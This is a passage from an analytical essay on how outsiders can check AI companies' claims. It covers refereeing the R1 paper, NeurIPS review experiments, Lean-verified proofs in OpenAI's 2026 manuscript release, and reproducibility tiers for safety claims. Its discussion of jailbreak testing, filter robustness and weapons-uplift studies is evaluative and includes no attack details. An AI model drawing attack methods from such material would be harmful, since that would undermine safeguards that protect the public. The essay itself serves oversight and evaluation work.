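A more important mistake is the team's claim that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behavior. Its own figures support this only for the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6 percent of those questions. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 percent, the worst result of any model in the comparison. A reader can find this in a minute by comparing the sentence with the table, but the supplement was 83 pages long, and a referee might easily have checked the mathematics and skimmed the rest. The 1989 cold fusion note was likewise published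 in a journal with its false gamma-ray peak.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by an AI governance researcher on a Springer Nature website, describes the researcher's critique of the R1 paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The post praises the technical work but objects that DeepSeek gave the number of its mathematics and programming problems without explaining where the data came from, how it collected them or whether it had the right to use them. This is a fair complaint. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, and *Nature* accepted the paper anyway. *Nature* could have refused, but a journal that wants to set a precedent for refereeing AI models has a reason to accept papers about them.

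The critic also calls the safety tests thorough but static. Even the jailbreak test used fixed lists of instructions and questions. A real attacker would read the model's refusal and try something else.

Kambhampati still disagreed with DeepSeek about what the results meant. The team had noticed that R1's predecessor wrote words such as "wait" more often as training went on, and took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. But the training rewarded every word that led up to a right answer, including the dead ends, so Kambhampati doubted that the text showed much about how the model had reached the answer. He still thought that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which let other people debate the results properly.

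Refereeing improved the R1 paper but did not hold back the model's release or use. People had already downloaded the model 10.9 million times when the paper came out, and much of the year's research on similar training drew on it. If the referees had found a fatal error in July, they could have kept the paper out of *Nature* but could not have recalled the model.

R1 was also unusually easy to referee, because referees who doubted a result could run the model themselves. A company with a closed model would have to arrange special access for referees or ask them to trust its results. Science News reported that AI companies rarely offer a model for this kind of examination.

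### Two committees for the same paper

A single refereed paper can't show how reliable refereeing is, because other referees might have judged it differently. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how often that happens by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees and comparing their decisions. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked back at the experiment they ran in 2014. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported on a larger one from 2021.

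| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | About half | 50.6% |

The figures for random decisions assume that two committees each accept a share *p* of the papers at random. They then disagree about a paper with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 35.1 percent at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7 percent. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but the improvement was smaller than authors might hope.

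Most of the disagreement, however, was about taste. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the split decisions what had happened, and 48 percent of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. The organizers planned to accept any paper that either committee liked, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four of the 203 for such a flaw, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

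Cortes and Lawrence reached a similar conclusion from the scores. They treated each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers could see, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they corrected for harshness, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Identifying poor work would be the more useful skill for someone checking a safety report, though citations measure a paper's influence, not whether it is correct.

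In some of the 2021 experiment's split decisions, one committee noticed a wrong proof or a flaw in the method that the other missed. The committees agreed even less about ethics. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Referees of a 319-page system card might have as much trouble agreeing on which parts needed a closer look.

### Errors planted on purpose

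Nobody knows how many errors both NeurIPS committees missed, because the total number of errors in the papers is unknown. Medical researchers have avoided this problem by deliberately adding errors to papers.

The best-known trial involved 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts that the researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers that had already passed review, and that between 418 and 522 reviewers then examined each paper. The economist Blattman quotes the trial's abstract, which reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a test of this kind in which nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one major error.

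The trial mainly tested whether training would help, and the training made little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, also found that training reviewers did not improve their reviews.

Journals usually ask more than one referee, which does help. If each of three referees has a probability *q* of noticing an error, and they work independently, the chance that at least one will notice it is

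1 − (1 − *q*)³.

More than 60 percent of the *BMJ* reviewers noticed that patients were assigned to treatments in a biased way, so three referees would all miss that error only about 6 percent of the time. But the average reviewer found just 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper. If the biased assignment accounts for 0.6 of those, reviewers found the other eight only about 25 percent of the time on average, and three referees would all miss a typical one 42 percent of the time.

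The low counts probably make reviewers look worse than they are. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a similar test with eight planted errors recalled telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look for more. Three such flaws are enough for a journal to reject a paper. An AI company releasing its model anyway needs the whole list, because any error the referee doesn't mention will stay in the card.

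Wilder, who helps oversee reviewing at NeurIPS, finds in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* that most reviews don't help much in deciding whether to accept a paper. He thinks language models now catch errors in proofs and code, and departures from standard practice, better than the average reviewer does. He proposes having them certify that a paper's methods are sound. He would not let a few models decide which papers are important, because researchers would all start tailoring their papers to the same models.

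Using an AI model as a referee could answer the companies' objection that journals are too slow. A model can read 319 pages in minutes, and would probably have noticed that the refusal rates for R1 and o1 had been swapped. But the mistake was visible only because the supplement gave R1's rates twice, in a table and in the text, and the two didn't match. Neither a model nor a human could find such an error without something to compare the numbers with.

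### A system card and nothing else

Suppose a journal sends the system card for Claude Fable 5 to three referees. They are experts with plenty of time, but they have only the card, not the model, the test logs or the test questions.

They could do a lot with it. They would notice if the text claimed more than the figures supported, as DeepSeek's did about illegal behavior. They would ask for missing settings and comparisons. They could also work out whether a difference between two models meant anything. A score *p* on a test of *n* independent questions has a standard error of roughly

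√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

which for a model that gets 80 percent on 100 questions is 4 percentage points. A lead of two points on such a test is not worth announcing. And if the referees compared Anthropic's current safety framework with the previous one, they could find out whether the company had changed a threshold.

But referees would probably have missed the errors that Anthropic corrected, such as the figures under the wrong model's name and the wrong effort setting for Vending-Bench, because they looked plausible. An expert on AI testing would be no more likely than anyone else to spot such mistakes, while an assistant with the test records could have found them by checking the report against those records.

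Referees would find selective reporting even harder to detect. Suppose a company runs a test ten times, gets scores with a standard deviation of two points, and publishes only the highest. On average, that score would be about three points above the true mean. The referees would see one ordinary-looking score and no sign of the other nine. They could ask how many times the company ran the test, but they would have to rely on the company's answer.

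| Error | Could the referees catch it? | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The text claims more than the figures support | Yes | The card itself |
| A setting, comparison or margin of error is missing | Yes, but only the company can supply it | The company's answer |
| The company has loosened a safety threshold | Yes, if they look up the old one | Earlier versions of the framework |
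| A score belongs to a different model | Only if it clashes with another figure | The test logs |
| The company reports the best of ten runs | No | Logs of every run |
| The answer key is wrong | No | The test questions and answers |
| Test questions were in the training data | No, though they can ask for a newer test | The training data, or questions written later |
| A jailbreak that nobody tried defeats the filter | No | The model, and time to attack it |

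Referees would be worse off in one respect than the physicists who read the Utah paper. A graph in that paper revealed the error because it lacked a Compton edge, whereas a system card usually gives a percentage instead of a graph. If Anthropic printed every question and answer behind a score, readers could look for similar signs of error, but for tests on biological weapons or cyberattacks, it would also be publishing instructions for causing harm.

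An editor could insist that the referees see such material in confidence. But referees for NeurIPS and most journals are unpaid volunteers, so three of them are unlikely to spend several weeks on a company's logs and then try to break its filters. Referees who did would be doing the job of the assessors with confidential access discussed in "Outside assessors in place of referees", and they should be paid for it.

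## Capability claims that outsiders can check for themselves

Referees with only a system card would have to trust the company about its test logs, its repeated runs and its training data. For some capability claims an outsider needs none of these, because the result itself is there to test. The *checkability* of a claim is how little an outsider must take on the developer's word to find out whether it is true. By that measure, capability claims fall into a rough order, with the most checkable at the top:

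| Claim | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Read the formal statement and run the checker | Almost nothing about the theorem |
| A result on an open-weight model | Run the same model on the same test, or on a newer one | What was in the training data |
| A result on a model open to paying users | Run the test through the company's service | The training data, and that the service runs the model the company tested |
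| A result on a restricted or unreleased model | Read what the company and its chosen partners publish | Nearly everything |

Anyone who suspected that DeepSeek's R1 had memorized old contest problems could download the model and test it on newer ones. Testing through a company's service is less dependable, because the company can change the model or switch it off, but outsiders can still do it carefully. Epoch AI, a research organization, runs models itself on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and publishes the exact prompt. The model may use up to a million tokens and must submit its answer as a short Python program. Epoch also publishes the logs for the questions it has made public. For the private questions, readers have to trust Epoch rather than the developer.

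When a model is unreleased, outsiders can often test only related models. In early 2025, before the public could easily use OpenAI's o3, the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* examined o3-mini, a smaller model that was already available. With a Python tool, o3-mini solved 32 percent of FrontierMath, which seemed close to the result of more than 25 percent that OpenAI had announced for o3. Yet o3-mini solved none of the recent problems the post tried from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. When OpenAI released o3 that April, Epoch's own test gave it about 10 percent on FrontierMath. This did not prove the announced figure false, because the settings, the questions and the model itself may all have differed. But outsiders could not have discovered the discrepancy until the release, four months after the announcement.

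### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted to a public repository 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 mathematics problems. No journal had refereed them, but mathematicians could read the full papers from the first day. Chemists had no full paper to check when cold fusion was announced in March 1989.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the 722 came with some code in Lean, a formal language for proofs, but these three did not, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard points out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

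Outsiders began sorting the rest at once. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) listed 188 of the papers as they stood on 7 October, mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and marked the groups that had Lean proofs. He also quoted OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By 10 October, 14 more proofs had needed repairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) considered this normal for research at this level.

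One of the papers they reviewed proves in 199 pages that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Few people could referee the paper in a week, but its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. An outsider had already repeated the check.

Another paper, on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. It is only 62 pages long, but it depends on two other papers from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The sign error had shown how a mistake in one manuscript could invalidate others. If each of the three papers has a 95 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent,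 the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86 percent.

These manuscripts also provide some evidence of how often unrefereed claims turn out to be wrong, which the cold fusion case can't provide. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs would be about 2.4 percent of the release, and Buzzard still counted only three withdrawals in mid-November. That is a low rate for work no referee had seen, but it is a minimum, because finding errors requires close reading and nobody could read 722 research papers closely in five weeks.

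### What the checker certifies

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The proof can use results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

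Lean can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives the example of two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The code states something false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the lines as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

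A false statement is therefore fairly harmless, because the missing proof reveals the error. A true statement that is easier to prove than the advertised theorem is worse. If someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally restricted *n* to 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat knew, and a careless reader might believe the whole theorem had been checked.

Something similar happened in October, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. The claimed result of one paper is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Leech and colleagues had written in October that 42 percent of the results came with complete certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the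 formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard's count suggests that some of those certificates were incomplete.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the statements easily, but not always. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If one of the 26 were defined wrongly, a real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

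A reader also has to run the code, which can require a very large computer. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which he could compile it.

A Lean proof that compiles may still contain gaps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an axiom, an assumption that the proof may use freely. A reader can find both with a simple command that lists everything a theorem assumes. The kernel might also have a bug that lets a false proof through, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of one in August 2026. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker makes such an error much less likely.

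A formal proof also has to be available before anyone can check it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a formal proof of a formula in theoretical physics. Contributors to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) could not work out what the proof was or what language it was in, and the paper described checks by hand. Until OpenAI published the file, outsiders had to take the company's word that the proof was formal.

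### Checkers and referees

Hales turned to formal proof because refereeing had disappointed him. In 1998 he proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After several years, a journal's referees reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check all of it. Hales and others then produced a formal version, which took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

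Machine checking can also find mistakes that referees missed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of journal pages by about a hundred mathematicians. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that while formalizing it at Axiom they found an issue in a published argument for one of its main steps and took another route. When medical researchers planted nine major errors in a paper, the average referee found fewer than three, whereas Lean's kernel checks every step of a formal proof.

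*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers in Lean. Outsiders can use the same method to check the half of OpenAI's manuscripts that had no Lean code, without waiting for the company or finding referees. They still have to make sure that the AI has formalized the right statement.

Journals still have a role when software can check a proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (May 2026) reported that journals had accepted papers based on Axiom's machine-checked proofs, to which human mathematicians had added an academic explanation. Because Lean had checked the logic, the referees could concentrate on whether the work was interesting, new and readable. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that referees would disagree about those qualities, but their disagreement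 would not affect whether the proofs were correct.

Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, makes a more basic objection. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not studied the proofs and convinced himself. He was troubled that people considered the October problems solved on the day of the release. He thinks mathematicians learn by testing their own intuitions against a skeptic's questions, and that a certificate does not provide this test.

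This is a good argument that mathematicians still have work to do, but a weak reason to doubt the theorems. Mathematicians have always relied on one another's results because nobody can check them all, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". A mathematician who cites a refereed theorem without studying the proof also appeals to authority, and can't rerun the referee's check. OpenAI's advisers seem to agree with Friedman about the remaining work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes them as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

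### Whose idea was it?

A proof checker can't show who had an idea first, and some of the angriest complaints about OpenAI's mathematics in 2026 concerned credit. At the start of August, the company announced ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released, on problems that had supposedly "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". It also posted Lean formalizations, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

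One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in 1,000 or more dimensions. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the proof relied on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but presented it as new. Miller said that the case "points to research misconduct". The model also found a group that is not sofic, meaning roughly that simpler groups cannot approximate it. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

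Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit these ideas properly in the paper, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the announcement. OpenAI later corrected the claim about a decade without progress.

The next dispute was about timing. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that a smoothly forced fluid can break down, with its velocity growing without bound in finite time. This was its answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, and it published a Lean version. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working privately on such questions for about a year. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) sets out the two sides:

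| Date in 2026 | What happened, and whose account it is |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain key results on related fluid equations (Buckmaster) |
| 22 August | Lean verifies their first AI-generated proof (Buckmaster) |
| 1 September | OpenAI sets its agents to work after hearing rumors that two of the prize problems had been solved (OpenAI) |
| 3 September | Buckmaster contacts an OpenAI mathematician, having heard that news of his progress had reached the company (Buckmaster) |
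| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach their result (OpenAI) |

The two sides also disagree about what they said to each other in private. Both could be right about the dates in the table and still disagree about how much credit to give a rumor. Knowing that a problem can be solved helps people solve it, and that help doesn't appear in any proof file. Steven Jones and the Utah chemists had a very similar quarrel in 1989.

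Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that week warning that competition between AI companies could damage their subject. About forty mathematicians had met with OpenAI in August and asked it not to publish results only in blog posts or tweets, according to *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

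OpenAI made some changes for the October release. It consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, set up procedures for revisions and citations, and promised better citations and clearer writing in future, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counts 16,576 references to the work of 9,399 human authors across the 722 manuscripts. An average of 23 references per manuscript is respectable, but a long bibliography can still omit the paper an idea came from.

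The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied that the group did not speak for all mathematicians, but he also wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

Three weeks later OpenAI tried something closer to what the critics wanted. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's newest manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to study each result and advise on how to release it. A shepherd cannot refuse publication, but can do much of what a good editor does, including finding people who should have been cited.

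### A theorem and the model that proved it

OpenAI claimed that the zeta function has no zeros in the excluded region and that its model found the proof with as little human help as OpenAI described. Anyone can check the mathematics, but outsiders cannot check how much help the model had, because OpenAI had not released it. The model's claimed ability therefore ranks lowest in how easily outsiders can check it, even when its theorems rank highest.

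The psychologist Gary Marcus was referring to the model when he wrote that the announcement "would never pass peer review". In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he complained that readers knew nothing about its architecture, training or failure rate, and so could not tell whether its ability would extend beyond mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported similar objections from researchers. These objections do not apply to the theorems, because a proof's validity does not depend on how it was produced.

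Marcus was also a little unfair about the failure rate. Willison noticed in August that OpenAI had not said how many problems Astra failed to solve, but in October the company said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. It reported results on 372 of them (9 percent). According to Leech and colleagues, it claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of those 372, which is about 6 percent of all the problems the model was given.

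Unreported failures affect benchmark scores and proofs differently. A company that runs a benchmark ten times and reports only the best score has misled its readers. If it tries 4,000 problems and publishes only the proofs that worked, those proofs are still valid, but readers who don't know about the other attempts will overestimate the model.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it got the results. It estimated that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of work by its ChatGPT Pro service, and Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most problems got a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders have no logs to check whether people steered the other attempts. The best test would be to give the model new problems after its release and see how many it solves.

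### An enzyme that two teams found

Outsiders usually can't check a biology claim by running a file. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. The system's function was still unknown as of early October.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October) adds that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In September, Anthropic had told The New York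 Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*) that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

Biologists can settle part of this without trusting either side. They can use the DNA sequences to search the databases for the system, and some months of laboratory work may show what it does. If Mestre is right that the Copenhagen team had found the same thing, the biology is more likely to be correct, because two groups would have reached it. But the overlap would also weaken the capability claim, which was that an AI made a discovery on its own.

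To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know what instructions the agents got, who chose which leads to follow, and whether anything from Copenhagen reached the model or the people running it. Anthropic has those records. A referee for a biology journal would probably ask for the sequences and a laboratory experiment, and might accept the paper without asking who had directed the search.

### Hacking ability behind a restricted release

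When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it would not release the model generally because the model's hacking ability had improved so much. It gave selected organizations access to help them secure their own software. Most security researchers therefore could not test the claimed ability themselves.

The maintainers of a piece of software can run a working attack on it and watch it succeed, so, as with a Lean proof, they don't have to trust the person who sent it. But publishing the attack before the flaw is fixed would help criminals, so most outsiders have to wait. One successful attack, like one theorem, also shows little about how often the model fails, how much help it had, or whether a cheaper model could have done the same.

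Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That gain is harder to judge from outside because it depends on which flaws people and older tools would have found anyway. The review is useful because it weighs Anthropic's claim instead of accepting it whole or dismissing it as marketing. However, Epoch had only the evidence that others had chosen to publish, so it could not run the decisive comparison.

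Outsiders were then nearer to the position of the laboratories in April 1989, which had a striking claim, a partial account of it and no cell from Utah to test. They were worse off in one way, because a chemist could buy palladium and build a poor copy of the cell, but nobody could do the same for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's description. Refereeing would not have helped much, because referees would have read the same description. The mathematicians of October 2026 could check whether a formalized theorem was true without a referee, and in less time than an editor takes to recruit one.

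A wider release does not always let outsiders test a capability claim. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of one of its abilities. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June, filters still kept ordinary customers from testing that ability.

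## Safety claims: where the comparison with a discovery fails

Nobody can check Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards were "robust enough for a general release" with software, the way Lean checks a formal proof, and a customer who tries a few attacks and fails learns very little. Better access would help, but the claim would still be harder to check than a theorem. Claiming that a model is safe enough to release differs from claiming to have produced fusion in ways that weaken the case for journal review, but not the case for having someone outside the company check the claim.

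### Safe enough to release

Pons and Fleischmann claimed that fusion had occurred in a flask, which was true or false regardless of anyone's preferences. A claim that an AI system is "safe enough" compares a risk with a limit that somebody has to choose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the limits used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, so a referee could not check a measurement against them. The study scored only what companies had put in writing, and some may be more careful in practice, but a referee would also have only the written frameworks to judge.

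A safety claim is also usually a claim that something is absent. In 1989 a single cell that reliably ran hot would have vindicated the Utah chemists, however many others stayed cool. For a filter it is the other way round, because one working jailbreak refutes the claim and no number of failed attacks can prove it. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate *p* could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as the solution of

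(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3 ÷ *n*.

Even if testers fail in 3,000 attempts, one attempt in 1,000 might still succeed. A million attempts on the released model could then produce about 1,000 successes. Even this estimate assumes that criminals attack in the same ways as the testers did.

Careless work therefore does a different kind of harm. Bad calorimetry in Utah produced a false discovery, which rivals with better instruments were eager to expose. A bad test for a dangerous ability usually detects nothing, and a negative result allows the company to release the model. Believers in cold fusion complained that the laboratories with negative results had not tried hard enough to reproduce the effect. A critic can make the same complaint about a developer that looks for a danger and doesn't find it. Referees would be right to ask how hard the testers had tried, but they would need the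 test logs for a full answer.

Refereeing also works best when nobody has to act on the answer yet. An editor can send a fusion paper back with questions and wait a year for the reply, but a company with a finished model has to decide what to do with the evidence available, as does a government. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

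A company can make a sensible decision about a model before anyone has settled whether it is dangerous. In 2025 several companies, including Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. thezvi's *Claude 4 You* quotes Anthropic's statement announcing stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. A referee asked whether the model was dangerous would have had to answer, correctly, that nobody knew, but that would not have told Anthropic what to do. The deadline is still a poor excuse for making a reassuring claim on thin evidence, because a company can add safeguards or wait.

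AI models are also soon replaced. Deuterium behaves in palladium as it did in 1989, so a sound paper about it would still be useful, but a safety finding about one model is soon out of date. Journals could still referee the test methods that companies reuse, but findings about individual models need a quicker check. Open-weight models are an exception, because people can keep using downloaded copies for years and the developer can't recall them. A slow review of such a model is still useful, although it would be much more useful before the release.

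Finally, some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. A company that withholds its test questions about biological weapons has a better reason than the University of Utah, which withheld details to protect its patents, but the company's readers are no better informed.

### The least reproducible claims

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. They call this an "evidential inversion", because researchers in most of machine learning expect fuller disclosure for more important results. Their concern is with claims that support a decision. A score on a test is only a description, but it becomes a safety claim when the authors use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit to release. They distinguish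 five main types:

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the judging method, the scoring rules and the model version | The prompts, the raters' instructions and the reason for the threshold |
| Better alignment | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The training setup, the model that scored answers during training, the tests and the original model | The scoring model and the tests |
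| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no weapons uplift above the threshold | The protocol, the threshold with its rationale, and the scope of the tests | The protocol and the rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the principles used in training, the scoring rules and the model | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, methods, scoring criteria and raters' qualifications | Clear methods and independent access |

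Vishwarupe and colleagues rate reproducibility as high for ordinary image-recognition results and near zero for a company's overall conclusion about large-scale risk. These ratings are their own judgments, so the contrast is a plausible summary of the field rather than a measurement. Their main example, Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, is well chosen. They picked it because no company they could observe had been more cooperative. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and another outside group published evaluations. Important parts of the risk assessment were still redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

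They want the NeurIPS conference to make authors list each safety claim in a paper, state exactly which system they tested and under what conditions, and assign the evidence to one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds little risk | Everything an outsider needs to rerun the test | The full claim |
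| Controlled | Publication would be dangerous, but confidential review is possible | The evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | A strong claim with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, and never "below the threshold" or "safe to release" |

The proposal's restricted tier is clever because it lets authors keep information secret but requires them to give up any conclusion that depends on it. This answers the usual objection that dangerous tests can't be published, since the danger is a reason for secrecy but not a reason to believe the result.

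The proposal has two practical weaknesses. First, its confidential panel of five to seven members would spend a combined 40 to 60 hours on each paper and take at most five papers in a pilot year. That is about one working day per member per paper, which seems short for judging a test of weapons knowledge. Second, the rules would apply only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, whereas companies make most of their claims about particular releases in system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies do submit their most important technical work because they want the legitimacy, and that readers learn something about a claim when a company refuses even confidential review. Readers would learn more if they expected such a review. A government or a large customer could create that expectation by applying the same three tiers to system cards, without involving a conference.

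### "No meaningful uplift to weapons makers"

The proposal is easier to judge on a real kind of claim. Companies often want to say that a model gives no meaningful *uplift* to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons, meaning that it would not help them much beyond what they could already do. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite a definition of the most direct test, the human uplift study. Researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do on a task:

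uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

Suppose 50 people are in each group and five in each succeed. The measured uplift is zero, but its 95 percent margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the model might have raised the success rate from 10 percent to more than 20 percent. To narrow the margin to two points, the researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group. Researchers can therefore truthfully report "no significant uplift" when their study was too small to detect it.

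The public tier is unsuitable here because a weapons maker would want the tasks and the good answers. Under the controlled tier, a panel could read the tasks, see how the researchers chose the participants, and check whether the company had fixed its threshold before it saw the results. These checks would answer most of a good referee's questions. If the company refused to show the panel anything, it could mention the study but could not use it to justify a release.

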